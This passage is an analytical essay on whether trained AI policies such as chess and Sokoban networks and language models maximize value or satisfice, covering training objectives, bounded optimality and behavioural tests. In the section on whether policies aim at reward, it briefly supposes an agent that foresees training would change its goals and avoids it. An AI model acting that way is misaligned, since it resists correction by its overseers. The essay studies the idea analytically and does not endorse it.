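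The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favored safe play. When the researchers changed the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

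Playing a safe move when a winning one is available does not fit satisficing here, though it may look like it. An earlier layer had already ranked the winning move first, and a satisficer would have stopped at that move because it meets any standard of value that the safe move meets.

The training objective didn't favor caution either. Leela's network learns to predict how the full engine's search divides its effort among possible moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of the effort. They concluded that the network had learned a preference for safety that works well in most games but fails in these positions.

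### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without an explicit model of how its actions change the board. Its network runs through three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move, so it isn't strictly a one-pass policy and has some of the repetition that Millidge expected search to need.

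Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes to predict, from the activations for a single square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Across the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent's behavior by altering these plans in its activations.

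Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in an agent of the same design. The agent stores its plans in what they call path channels, each with one number per square. A high number means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it in the channel's direction.

When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. When they rewrote the path channels to indicate a different move, the agent made that move 88.1% of the time.

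The network extends each route one square at a time. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

Erasing blocked routes tests whether a route works, not how good it is. The suppression step does take a maximum, but over activation strength, which may only loosely follow value because the network extends straight paths more strongly than turns. Sokoban isn't a good game for testing whether the agent looks for the best plan or just one that works, since any set of routes that puts every box on a target solves the level, and there is little more to gain. The agent clearly plans, but these experiments don't show that it compares plans by value.

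### A theorem about world models

To plan ahead, an agent needs a world model, which predicts the result of each action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent capable of a wide enough range of goals must have such a model encoded in its policy.

Their agents act in a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal of up to n steps that it must complete in order, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

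$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and an outcome that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and 0.05 when it can handle 201.

The proof extracts these probabilities by making the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that works only some of the time, and its task is to make the lever work either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times. A competent robot will pursue whichever outcome is more likely. One can estimate the lever's reliability by repeating the task with other numbers and noting where the robot switches goals.

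The theorem does not cover agents that only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this type can have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to a policy with a single fixed objective, such as winning at chess, because it requires an agent that accepts many goals.

Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves the agent has a world model, not that it plans with one. Someone could use a planning program to find the best action for every combination of situation and goal, then print the answers in a table. The table would meet the theorem's conditions, and one could recover a world model from it. But an agent using the table would only look up the right row. All the planning would have happened before the table was printed, much as Millidge describes for trained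 networks.

### Language models and search during use

None of these experiments looked inside a language model, and the evidence their papers cite about language models is less direct. Jenner and colleagues mention Pal and colleagues (2023), who could partly predict a model's upcoming words from its activations at earlier positions. We would expect a planner to have information about later words. But a network may contain information that it doesn't use, and Pal and colleagues did not focus on whether this information affected the next word.

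Sandmann and colleagues cite two findings that make it harder to infer a method from a model's answers. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general procedure. Halawi and colleagues (2024) found that when a prompt contains false examples, the correct answer can be readable in a model's middle layers and then be overridden in later ones. This override resembles the dropped chess moves, though it doesn't involve planning. These results leave open whether a single pass of a language model ever compares possible continuations by value.

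A written answer takes many passes, however, and each word becomes part of the input to the next pass. Millidge pointed out that an optimizer could form across several passes even if none fits inside one, and he considered step-by-step reasoning a very basic kind of direct optimization. If a model writes three travel plans, works out the cost of each and recommends the cheapest, it has compared the options by value in its text, even if each pass only produced the next word.

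Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always include such a comparison, since a model may write down one plan and follow it. Sandmann and colleagues also point out that a single chain of reasoning lacks a correction that tree search provides. When the chess engine finds a good result deep in the tree, it raises the estimated value of the moves that lead there, which can overcome the network's initial preference for another move. Without this correction, a chain of reasoning finds a solution only as often as the model tends to produce the steps that lead to it.

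A program around the network can also make the comparison. In rejection sampling, the network writes several answers, a second model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. This is an argmax over estimated value, but only among the answers the network wrote. A commenter on Millidge's essay contrasted rejection sampling with using the same scores as rewards in training, which amortizes the search for good answers.

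With enough search, the full Leela engine finds the winning moves that its network drops. The network's bias toward safe moves still slows the search in those puzzles, because the engine searches more of the wrong moves early on. Whether a deployed system compares options by value therefore depends on the surrounding program as well as the network.

### If the policy makes no comparison

Suppose Millidge's claim holds for some policy, and it never compares actions by value. The policy then isn't looking for the best action, but that alone doesn't make it a satisficer, because satisficing also involves a comparison. Simon's house seller compares each offer with $15,000, though not with the other offers. A policy that simply maps situations to actions doesn't compare actions with each other or with a standard.

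To find an aspiration level inside a network, researchers would need to identify an internal estimate of an option's value and a threshold that the estimate has to reach. Raising the threshold should make the network reject options it accepted before. None of the experiments on Leela or the Sokoban agents tested for this. The closest mechanism erases blocked routes in Sokoban, but it responds to obstacles, not to low value.

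Even if a network doesn't compare actions, that doesn't explain why it falls short of the best one. Looking up an action in a printed table of the best actions involves no comparison, yet the result is always the best action. A network that works similarly falls short only to the extent that its learned answers differ from the best ones. Those differences could be random errors, a consistent bias, or a pattern that looks like a fixed standard of "good enough".

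## Does approximating an argmax make a policy a maximizer?

One reply to Millidge is that a trained policy may never compare actions, but this doesn't matter. On this view, training keeps changing the network so that its actions have higher value. This moves the policy toward the best action in each situation, so any other action is an error. Similarly, a wrong digit in a printed table of square roots is an error even though the table does no arithmetic.

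The argument's weak point is the claim that training moves the policy toward the best action, because whether it does depends on the training signal. With the four actions worth 10, 8, 5 and 0, a perfect network would behave as follows.

| Training signal | What a perfect network does | Shortfall in value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward equal to the action's value | Always takes the 10 | 0 |
| Examples from a search that always finds the best action | Always takes the 10 | 0 |
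| Examples from people who take the 10 or the 8 equally often | Takes each half the time | 1 |
| Pass/fail reward with the bar at 7 | Takes the 10 and the 8 in any proportion | Anything from 0 to 2 |

### Training on value

The reply works best for reinforcement learning in which the reward is the value itself. The network tries an action, and training makes that action more or less likely depending on the reward. In the standard method, which the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) derives, a higher reward increases the action's probability more.

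Suppose the network has one adjustable score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax. On average, training then changes the score of action a in proportion to

$$p(a)\,\bigl(V(a) - \bar V\bigr)$$

where V̄ is the average value of the policy's current choices. A policy that takes all four actions equally often averages 5.75, so training raises the scores of both the 10 and the 8. Once the policy splits its choices evenly between those two, the average is 9, and training lowers the score of the 8. The training process does apply a standard of "good enough", namely the current average, but the standard rises as the policy improves, until only the 10 meets it.

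Training can stall before the policy learns to take the best action. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) points out that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no push away from it. In the formula, if the policy always takes the 8, the probability of the 10 is zero, so the push toward it is zero too. If the policy takes the 10 once in a thousand choices, the push is still about 250 times weaker than when it takes the 10 half the time.

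This policy would be just as stuck if it always took the 0, so it doesn't keep taking the 8 because 8 is "good enough", though it may look that way from outside. An entropy bonus helps prevent such stalling, but with the bonus even a perfect network no longer takes the 10 every time.

### Training on examples

A network can instead learn by copying known solutions, which reinforcement learning researchers call behavioral cloning. If the solutions come from a search that always finds the best action, a perfect copy always takes the action worth 10. If the search finds that action only nine times in ten and otherwise returns the one worth 8, a perfect copy falls short by 0.2 on average.

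As Amos explains, a network trained to minimize its distance from the known solution isn't penalized according to how much value each error loses. Steering 4 degrees too far left may hit a wall while steering 4 degrees too far right does no harm, but both count as equally wrong. Copying known solutions can also fail when there are several best ones. If a driver can pass a tree equally well by steering 20 degrees left or right, a network that outputs a single angle minimizes its average squared error by driving straight into the tree.

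Suppose the examples come from people who take the 10 and the 8 equally often. A network trained to predict their choices does best when its probabilities match theirs. Its actions then average 9, the same as those of the satisficer with an aspiration level of 7, and a larger network would only copy the people more exactly. Each 8 is an error only relative to an objective that wasn't used in training.

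Copying an expert who makes random mistakes, however, can produce a program that outperforms him. *Transcendence* (2024) considers an expert who usually acts optimally but sometimes picks an action at random. If he picks at random 40% of the time, he takes the action worth 10 in 70% of cases and each other action in 10%, for an average of 8.3. A network that copies him and samples from its probabilities also averages 8.3. If the program always takes the network's most probable action, it averages 10.

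Always taking the most probable action doesn't remove satisficing. If people take the 8 in 51% of cases and the 10 in 49%, the most probable action is the 8, and always taking it raises the average shortfall from about 1 to 2. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), taking the most probable action helps when different experts' errors are uncorrelated. People who share a standard of "good enough" tend to fall short in the same situations, so their errors don't cancel out.

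A small change to the reward can determine whether a model matches frequencies or maximizes. Suppose the correct answer to a type of question is A 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model does best by always answering A. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the probability the model gave its answer from this reward, so confident answers earn less. Training then pushes the model toward giving A a probability of 70%.

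### Pass/fail rewards

Language models often learn from pass/fail rewards, where a program checks each answer and awards 1 or 0. If the bar is 7, the actions worth 10 and 8 both earn 1, and the other two earn 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such an objective gives the same score to every policy that always passes. A policy that always takes the 8 therefore scores as well as one that always takes the 10.

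The starting policy can heavily influence which of these policies training produces. For example, the earlier reference policy chose the 8 with probability 0.7 and each other action with probability 0.1. It passes with probability 0.8, so the formula gives a push of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the 8 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the 10. Training strengthens the 8 seven times as much as the 10, although the two actions earn the same reward.

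In theory, a KL penalty can prevent this drift. Dymetman shows that as the penalty becomes very weak, the best policy approaches the starting policy with the failing actions removed and the proportions among the passing ones unchanged. Here it would take the 8 87.5% of the time and the 10 12.5% of the time. The shortfall in value drops from 2.9 to 1.75, and further training will not reduce it.

Real networks usually can't represent this ideal policy exactly, and a weak penalty can then favor a policy very different from it. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five outputs pass. One candidate policy roughly keeps the starting proportions and passes 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and passes 98% of the time. When the penalty is weak enough, the second scores higher because its higher pass rate outweighs its distance from the starting policy.

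Judged by value, a policy that always passes looks like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 7. It never takes an action worth less than 7, and it gets no extra reward for choosing the 10 over the 8. But training has still maximized its chance of passing. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms increase some function of this chance. For the simplest algorithm, the function is the chance itself. For rejection sampling it is close to the logarithm of the chance, and for the widely used GRPO it is close to the arcsine of its square root. All of these functions are highest when the model is certain to pass.

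Maximizing and satisficing differ again when results are uncertain. If one action passes 97% of the time and another 99%, training favors the second, and it would favor one that passes 99.9% of the time even more. A satisficer that requires only a 95% chance would accept any of the three. Shinriki and colleagues describe a learning rule that satisfices in this way, due to Reverdy and colleagues. It has an aspiration level for the reward and a separate setting for how sure the agent must be of reaching that level before it stops exploring. A pass/fail reward sets the aspiration level but not how sure the agent must be, so no chance of passing below 100% is enough.

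### The best network of a given size

Even when the reward is value itself, a small network may be unable to take the best action in every situation. Suppose two situations are equally likely. Action X is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, action Z is worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and action Y is worth 8 in both. A network too small to tell the situations apart must treat them the same way. Always choosing Y earns 8, while always choosing X or Z earns only 5 on average. The best network of this size therefore always chooses Y, even though Y is not the best action in either situation.

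Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging programs by this standard. A program l is bounded-optimal if no program that the same machine can run would do better on average:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the program's expected value across the environments E. Perfect rationality instead requires the best possible response to every situation, even if no program could produce it in time. They give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, and claim that no program can play perfectly on it under tournament conditions. But at least one of the programs that fit in memory has the best expected result, and that program is bounded-optimal no matter how many good moves it misses.

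This makes it harder to call every departure from the best action an error. Y is worse than X in the first situation, but no change to the small network would raise its average. The network is not satisficing either, because neither it nor its training treats 8 as enough. A network that could distinguish the two situations would take X in the first and Z in the second, reducing the shortfall from 2 to 0.

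A bounded-optimal program is the result of an argmax over programs, but it doesn't necessarily compute an argmax over actions. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it. The designer or the training process does the maximizing, which is close to Millidge's position. Training seldom finds the best network of a given size, so a real network's shortfall will usually also include some ordinary error.

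For a limited network, what counts as best also depends on how the objective combines different situations. Suppose a model can either solve one question 90% of the time and another 10%, or solve each 45% of the time. The first option has the higher average, 50% against 45%. But *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. This gives more weight to questions the model rarely gets right, so the second option scores higher. Davis and Recht note that the choice of function doesn't change the optimum if the model is flexible enough to get every question right.

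### Counting the cost of search

Satisficing can also be a form of maximizing if the effort of searching is subtracted from the value of the chosen action. Suppose that each action examined subtracts 2. The satisficer with an aspiration level of 7 examines 1.67 of the four actions on average and gets an average of 9, which leaves about 5.7. With a level of 9, it always gets the 10 but examines 2.5 actions on average, which leaves 5.0. A level of 4 leaves about 5.2. The level of 7 is the best of the three, so a satisficer that uses it and stops at the 8 is maximizing value minus search effort.

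Russell and Subramanian trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 defined a type of rationality as maximizing expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. They also quote Simon, who wrote in 1976 that the overall problem is to find the best decision once the computation needed to reach it is taken into account.

But someone has to work out that 7 is the right level, as with the house seller's optimal prices. Here, anyone who knows enough to do that can pick the 10. More generally, deciding how long to think also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian say it is often harder than the original decision. A person who uses a level of 7 without working it out is satisficing, even if experience has made 7 a good choice.

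The claim could also become empty. If each look costs 4 instead of 2, the best of the three levels is 4, and stopping at the 5 is maximizing too. Many stopping points can be justified by choosing a suitable cost, so the argument explains something only if there is independent evidence of the cost.

The effort of searching explains even less about a network that answers in one pass, because the pass takes the same amount of computation whether the network outputs the 8 or the 10. A smaller network uses less computation, but that saving comes from the choice of network, which bounded optimality already covers.

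An aspiration level can still be part of a nearly optimal program. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs a series of procedures designed for increasingly long deadlines and stops when the quality of a result reaches a given level. With a suitable level, it does as well as the best program on difficult enough problems, if it runs on a machine that is faster by a constant factor. But the suitable level is the quality that a nearly optimal program would have reached in the time available, so whoever sets it must already have solved most of the optimization problem.

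### Is acting "as if" enough?

The reply to Millidge resembles a much older argument in economics. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) compared businesses to an expert billiard player who shoots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could solve them instantly. In the passage, which Evonomics quotes, Friedman is confident in this hypothesis because he believes players wouldn't be experts unless they could somehow reach essentially the same result. He doesn't claim that they make these calculations.

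Friedman argued similarly that businesses act as if they maximized profits, because those that don't come close are unlikely to survive. For a trained policy, training takes the place of competition. If treating the policy as a maximizer predicts what it does, Friedman's standard doesn't require the policy to compute anything in particular.

Simon thought the procedure mattered as well as the outcome. In 1976 he distinguished substantive rationality, or whether a choice suits the chooser's goals, from procedural rationality, or whether the chooser deliberated appropriately. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has likewise criticized "as if" theories. In one of his examples, a fielder can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land, by adjusting his running speed so that the angle of his gaze at the ball stays constant. Someone who had calculated the landing point could run straight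 there and wait, but a fielder who uses the gaze rule arrives at about the same time as the ball.

So two procedures with the same outcome can still differ in observable ways. In an ordinary position, assuming that a chess network will probably play the best move may be enough to predict what it does. That assumption gives the wrong prediction in the puzzles where Leela's network dropped a winning sacrifice. We can better predict its moves there by knowing that its later layers favor safe moves.

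An "as if" theory also has to specify what the policy acts as if it were maximizing. A policy that always clears the bar of 7 acts as if it were maximizing its chance of passing, but also as if it were satisficing on value. Both descriptions fit the same choices, and Friedman's standard alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Does the policy aim at reward?

Some AI safety researchers argue that reward is not the optimization target of a trained policy. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, but those computations needn't represent reward or be directed at getting it. These researchers compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making them pursue it above all else.

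Suppose an agent has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 each, and then enters a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it keeps going for raspberries and never reaches the blueberry, training can't reinforce going there. For the same reason, training didn't move the earlier policy that always took the 8 toward the 10. In a stronger version of the argument, the agent foresees that the blueberry would change its goals and avoids it for that reason.

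Critics reply that an agent able to foresee how training will change it should also be able to foresee the larger reward, and would act to get it. They add that there is strong reason to expect a policy aimed at reward, because it would earn more and training tends to find policies that earn more. But an agent that tries to finish its task and an agent that tries to collect reward may behave identically throughout training. They would then earn the same reward, so this argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

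If the policy aims at something other than reward, the final step of the reply to Millidge fails. Training may have selected the policy for high reward, but its low-reward actions aren't necessarily failed attempts to get more. The agent that passes up the blueberry falls short by 99 in reward, yet it may be very good at maximizing raspberries. It isn't satisficing either, because it isn't settling for an amount of reward that it considers good enough.

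### Learners with a built-in aspiration level

Learning rules with an explicit aspiration level make it easier to see what a satisficing policy would need. Shinriki and colleagues study one such rule, Risk-sensitive Satisficing, which scores each option relative to the aspiration level and picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose two options pay 0.6 and 0.7 on average. With a level of 0.65, each trial of the better option tends to raise its score relative to the other's, so the rule settles on it. With a level of 1.0, which neither option can reach, each trial lowers the chosen option's score relative to the other's, so the rule keeps switching. In the long run, it gives about 43% of its trials to the worse option, however much it learns about the two payoffs.

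Shinriki and colleagues observed this in 1,000 simulations with eight options. When they set the level at 1.0, total regret grew linearly. A version that lowered the level in response to observed payoffs had much less regret. This kind of persistent shortfall comes from a standard that is too high, even though people usually associate satisficing with low standards.

Michel and Ortner's rule, SAT-UCB, makes the switch between two procedures more explicit. If any option's average payoff reaches the level, the rule chooses among the options that do. Otherwise it explores, favoring options that could still turn out to be good.

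SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize an objective, moves further from maximization. In its simplest design, the agent tries to make its expected total equal a target, rather than meet or exceed it. An ordinary satisficer with a level of 7 may still take the 10, since it exceeds 7. An agent with a target of exactly 7 could take the 8 two-thirds of the time and the 5 one-third of the time. It could also take the 10 with 70% probability and the 0 with 30%, so the designers look for further criteria to rule out such extreme mixes.

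The agent uses a model of the world to calculate the highest and lowest totals it can expect from each state. It then picks one action whose expected total is at or below the target and another whose expected total is at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the overall expected total equals the target. After each step, it adjusts the target for the rest of the task. The designers assume that people must write this decision rule by hand, so their design excludes a single trained network that acts as the whole policy.

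However, a trained network can take an aspiration level as an input. A decision transformer learns from records of past behavior to predict which action came next, given the total reward that followed. A user who wants a total of 8 enters 8, and the network outputs actions like those that led to totals of about 8 in the records. Entering 10 may lead to a higher total.

In these designs, changing the level changes the choices without retraining. A policy trained on a pass/fail reward has no such setting. The bar of 7 is in the program that checks the answers, so raising it to 9 doesn't affect the finished network, which will keep taking the 8 until someone retrains it.

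## How can a satisficer be told apart from a noisy maximizer?

In the example with actions worth 10, 8, 5 and 0, the satisficer with an aspiration level of 7 chooses the 10 and the 8 equally often and never chooses the other two. The same choices could also be described as those of a maximizer that gains nothing from value above 7.

### Capped values

If we cap every value at 7, the four actions are worth 7, 7, 5 and 0. A maximizer of the capped values that breaks ties at random takes each of the two best actions half the time, as the satisficer does. For any aspiration level A, a satisficer that takes each acceptable action equally often chooses each action as often as a maximizer of min(V, A) that breaks ties at random. When no action reaches A, the cap changes nothing and the maximizer takes the best action, as does a satisficer that goes back for the best after looking at them all.

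Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, point out that their version of Simon's model makes the same choices as someone who examines every option and is indifferent only among the best ones.

Watching more choices can't distinguish a satisficer from a noisy maximizer, because their choices match on every set of actions. They differ in how many options they examine, but even this difference may not exist in a network that chooses in a single pass.

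Whether a policy satisfices depends on which value we measure it by. In chess, two moves that both win for certain are equally good if value means the chance of winning, so a policy that picks either has no shortfall. If value also counts how quickly the game ends, the same policy looks like a satisficer. The tests below assume that we fix the value in advance and don't cap it afterwards to fit the results.

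### Goals and ways of failing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). They proved the more general result that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy.

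At least three explanations fit every choice of a policy that always chooses the 8. The policy may aim for value but consistently underrate the 10. It may aim for 8s and be perfectly rational, in which case it has no shortfall. It could even aim to avoid the 8 and be as bad as possible at achieving that aim.

When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that this doesn't help. One can compute the policy from any explanation, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into the explanation "it wants to do exactly what it does", so that explanation is always close to the shortest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length. They conjecture that a sensible account of a person's wants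 and biases is longer, because it needs much more detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

Observing the agent in more situations doesn't help either, since the observer in the proof already knows the complete policy. An assumption about the goal or the planner helps if it doesn't come from the observations.

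Trained networks are an easier case than people, because engineers wrote the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that gave people tasks with known rewards and used their behavior to estimate how they err, including their temperature. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a known reward as helpful for working out an agent's beliefs. It also warns that a model with the wrong rewards can fit behavior perfectly but mispredict what the agent does when circumstances change. That is a good reason to change the values on offer instead of fitting the original choices more closely.

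Knowing the reward doesn't prove that the policy pursues it, as the raspberry collector showed. But we can still ask whether the policy's shortfall in this value behaves as if a fixed threshold caused it.

The estimates are less clear without a fixed value. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both the preferences and the decision errors of three language models. Each model played games in which it decided, for example, how many of ten tokens to give to a public good. Prompts specified what it should value, using 24 combinations of its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The researchers used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how much the choices varied.

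Abels and colleagues use a softmax choice rule with extra parameters for short-sighted planning, discounting of the future, repeating the last action, and random lapses. A small gift to the public good could come from indifference to the partner, short-sightedness, or discounting, and they note that these explanations can trade off against each other. They also had to fix the overall scale of the preferences, because doubling every value changes the choices in the same way as halving the temperature. Their rule has no aspiration level, so if one of the models did satisfice, the fit would have to attribute this to something else, perhaps imprecise choice.

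### Which random choices a satisficer can make

Aguiar and colleagues asked only whether a satisficer could have made someone's choices, given how often that person takes each option from each of several sets. Their satisficer has stable values and a stable aspiration level, and looks through the options in a random order.

Their first result is that a satisficer can produce any pattern of choices if its search order is unrestricted, so choices alone can't distinguish it from a noisy maximizer. For example, a satisficer that accepts all four actions would match the noisy maximizer if it looked first at the action worth 10 in 65% of cases, at the action worth 8 in 27%, and so on.

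They then assumed that every option has some chance of coming first in the search and that no two options have equal value. Under these assumptions, a satisficer could have made the choices if and only if two conditions hold. First, choice is random only among options that the chooser sometimes takes from every set containing them. Second, the choices don't imply a cycle, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a.

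Offering the example's actions in pairs shows what the first condition means.

| Actions on offer | Satisficer, A = 7 | Noisy maximizer, T = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| 8 and 5 | Always the 8 | 79% and 21% |
| 5 and 0 | Always the 5 | 90% and 10% |

The satisficer chooses randomly between the 10 and the 8 and is predictable everywhere else. A policy that always took the 10 over the 8 but split evenly between the 8 and the 5 would violate the condition. The even split would mean that both the 8 and the 5 are good enough, so the policy should sometimes take the 8 over the 10.

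The noisy maximizer also meets both conditions. It has some chance of taking every action from every set, so its choices fit a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0 whose search order favors better actions by the right amount. Aguiar and colleagues considered a stricter satisficing model, in which the same distribution of search orders applies to every set, but this doesn't exclude the noisy maximizer either. When every option has some chance of selection, the stricter model covers exactly the same choices as the random-utility model, which includes the softmax.

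This defense of satisficing explains little about a one-pass network, because it isn't clear what it would mean for such a network to look at one action first. And if every action meets the aspiration level, that level explains nothing, since the supposed search order produces the whole pattern.

A softmax chooser can't imitate a satisficer by splitting almost evenly between the 10 and the 8 while avoiding the 5 and the 0. To choose the 10 over the 8 only 55% of the time, it needs a temperature of about 10, and at that temperature it takes the 5 or the 0 in about 35% of choices from all four. Even at a temperature of 2.3, it takes one of them about 8% of the time, so the chance that it takes neither in 50 choices is about 1.4%. An even split with no bad choices is therefore good evidence against this kind of noise, though not against the capped-value maximizer.

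All of this requires a fixed aspiration level. In *Adaptive stochastic search*, Aguiar and Kimya (2019) let the level depend on the set of options and found that satisficing then allows more patterns of choice than random utility does. It can even produce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. If the level can vary freely, an observer can test very little.

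### Recording provisional choices

Final choices don't show how someone arrived at them, so Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, also recorded how people changed their selections while deciding. People chose from sets of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was an amount of money, about $4 on average, written out as arithmetic in words, such as "seven minus two plus four minus one". Working out each amount took either three or seven operations.

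Participants could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The program paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so it made sense to switch whenever they found a better option. The researchers collected 1,066 rounds from 76 students.

With 10 simple sums, the participants missed the best option 11% of the time and lost $0.42 on average. With 40 complex ones, they missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30 on average. Satisficers and noisy maximizers would both fall short like this, but they should reach their choices differently.

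A satisficer who works out one sum at a time should switch only to better options and stop once an option is good enough. For almost 70% of participants, more than nine in ten switches were to a better option. Caplin and colleagues then estimated an aspiration level for each type of round, assuming it varied a little from one decision to the next. Participants kept searching below this level and stopped above it in about 86% of cases with simple sums and 78% with complex ones, compared with 50% for someone who stopped at random.

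Participants whose first selection was good stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took longest, which is the opposite of what would happen if they were stopping after a certain time. AI agents also need to be checked for time-based stopping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), several agents with a stated search budget succeeded at least as often as agents under an enforced stopping rule, but they were stopping at the deadline, which their success rate alone didn't reveal.

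Caplin and colleagues also fitted a noisy maximizer who examines every option, with the Gumbel-type errors that produce the softmax, and let the size of the errors differ between types of round. With 40 simple options, the fitted errors had a standard deviation of $3.54, almost as much as the average option was worth. Even with errors this large, the simulated choosers did better than the real ones. With 40 complex options, the simulated choosers missed the best option 44% of the time and lost $2.48, while real people missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30. Such large errors would also have made people switch to worse options more often than they did.

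This is strong evidence against that noisy maximizer, which makes independent errors of equal size on every option. It is weaker evidence against one that makes consistent errors. The aspiration levels also varied across tasks. For simple sums, the level rose from $9.54 with 10 options to $15.54 with 40, although the number of options doesn't affect the level in the researchers' model of optimal search. An experimenter looking for a stable level in a network should therefore keep the type of task the same and change only the values.

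A one-pass network makes no provisional choices, unless researchers read off a move after each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. Changing the values is usually the more practical test.

### Changing one value at a time

Suppose the action worth 10 becomes worth 20. The satisficer still takes it half the time, because both values are above its threshold of 7, so its average rises to 14 and its shortfall grows from 1 to 6. The noisy maximizer now takes the best action about 99% of the time, because that action's strength rises from about 77 to almost 6,000 while the strengths of the other three still add up to 42. Its shortfall drops to about 0.1.

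If the 8 in the original values becomes a 6, the satisficer stops taking that action, which it had taken 50% of the time. Its shortfall falls from 1 to 0, so making one option worse improves its results. The noisy maximizer takes the action less often, 13% of the time instead of 27%, and its shortfall rises slightly, to 1.1.

Lowering the second action's value in small steps is more informative than lowering it in one large step. As the value falls from 7.1 to 6.9, the satisficer goes from taking the action half the time to never taking it, while the noisy maximizer goes from 20% to 19%. A real threshold would probably be blurred. If the aspiration level varies around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, an action worth 8 meets it about 84% of the time and one worth 6 about 16%. The satisficer's rate of taking the second action would then fall steeply around 7, but not all at once.

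A steep drop isn't enough by itself to identify a satisficer, however. A maximizer with no random error can produce one if it always overrates the second action by 3. It estimates the 8 as 11, so it takes that action over the 10 every time. As the action's true value falls, the maximizer keeps taking it until the value drops below 7, then stops completely because its estimate is now below 10. An observer could easily conclude that the policy has an aspiration level of 7.

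Repeating the test with the best action worth 12 distinguishes the two agents. The biased maximizer now switches when the second action falls below 9, because it compares the two actions' values, while the satisficer still switches below 7.

Adding 3 to every value also separates them. The softmax depends only on differences between values, so the noisy maximizer's choices don't change, and neither do the biased maximizer's. The actions are now worth 13, 11, 8 and 3, so three of them are good enough for the satisficer. It takes each of those a third of the time and falls short of the best action by about 2.3 on average.

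These changes would also reveal the kind of satisficing studied in *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024), where a chooser accepts any of the top k options, whatever they are worth. With k = 2, such a chooser would keep taking the second action after its value fell to 6, since it would still rank second. We can't tell from the choices alone why they fit this pattern. The chooser may, for example, have overlooked some options, or gone through them in order and stopped.

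If a policy responds to the 20, that is evidence only against a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level, since a satisficer whose level rose to 14 would respond too.

### Order and repetition

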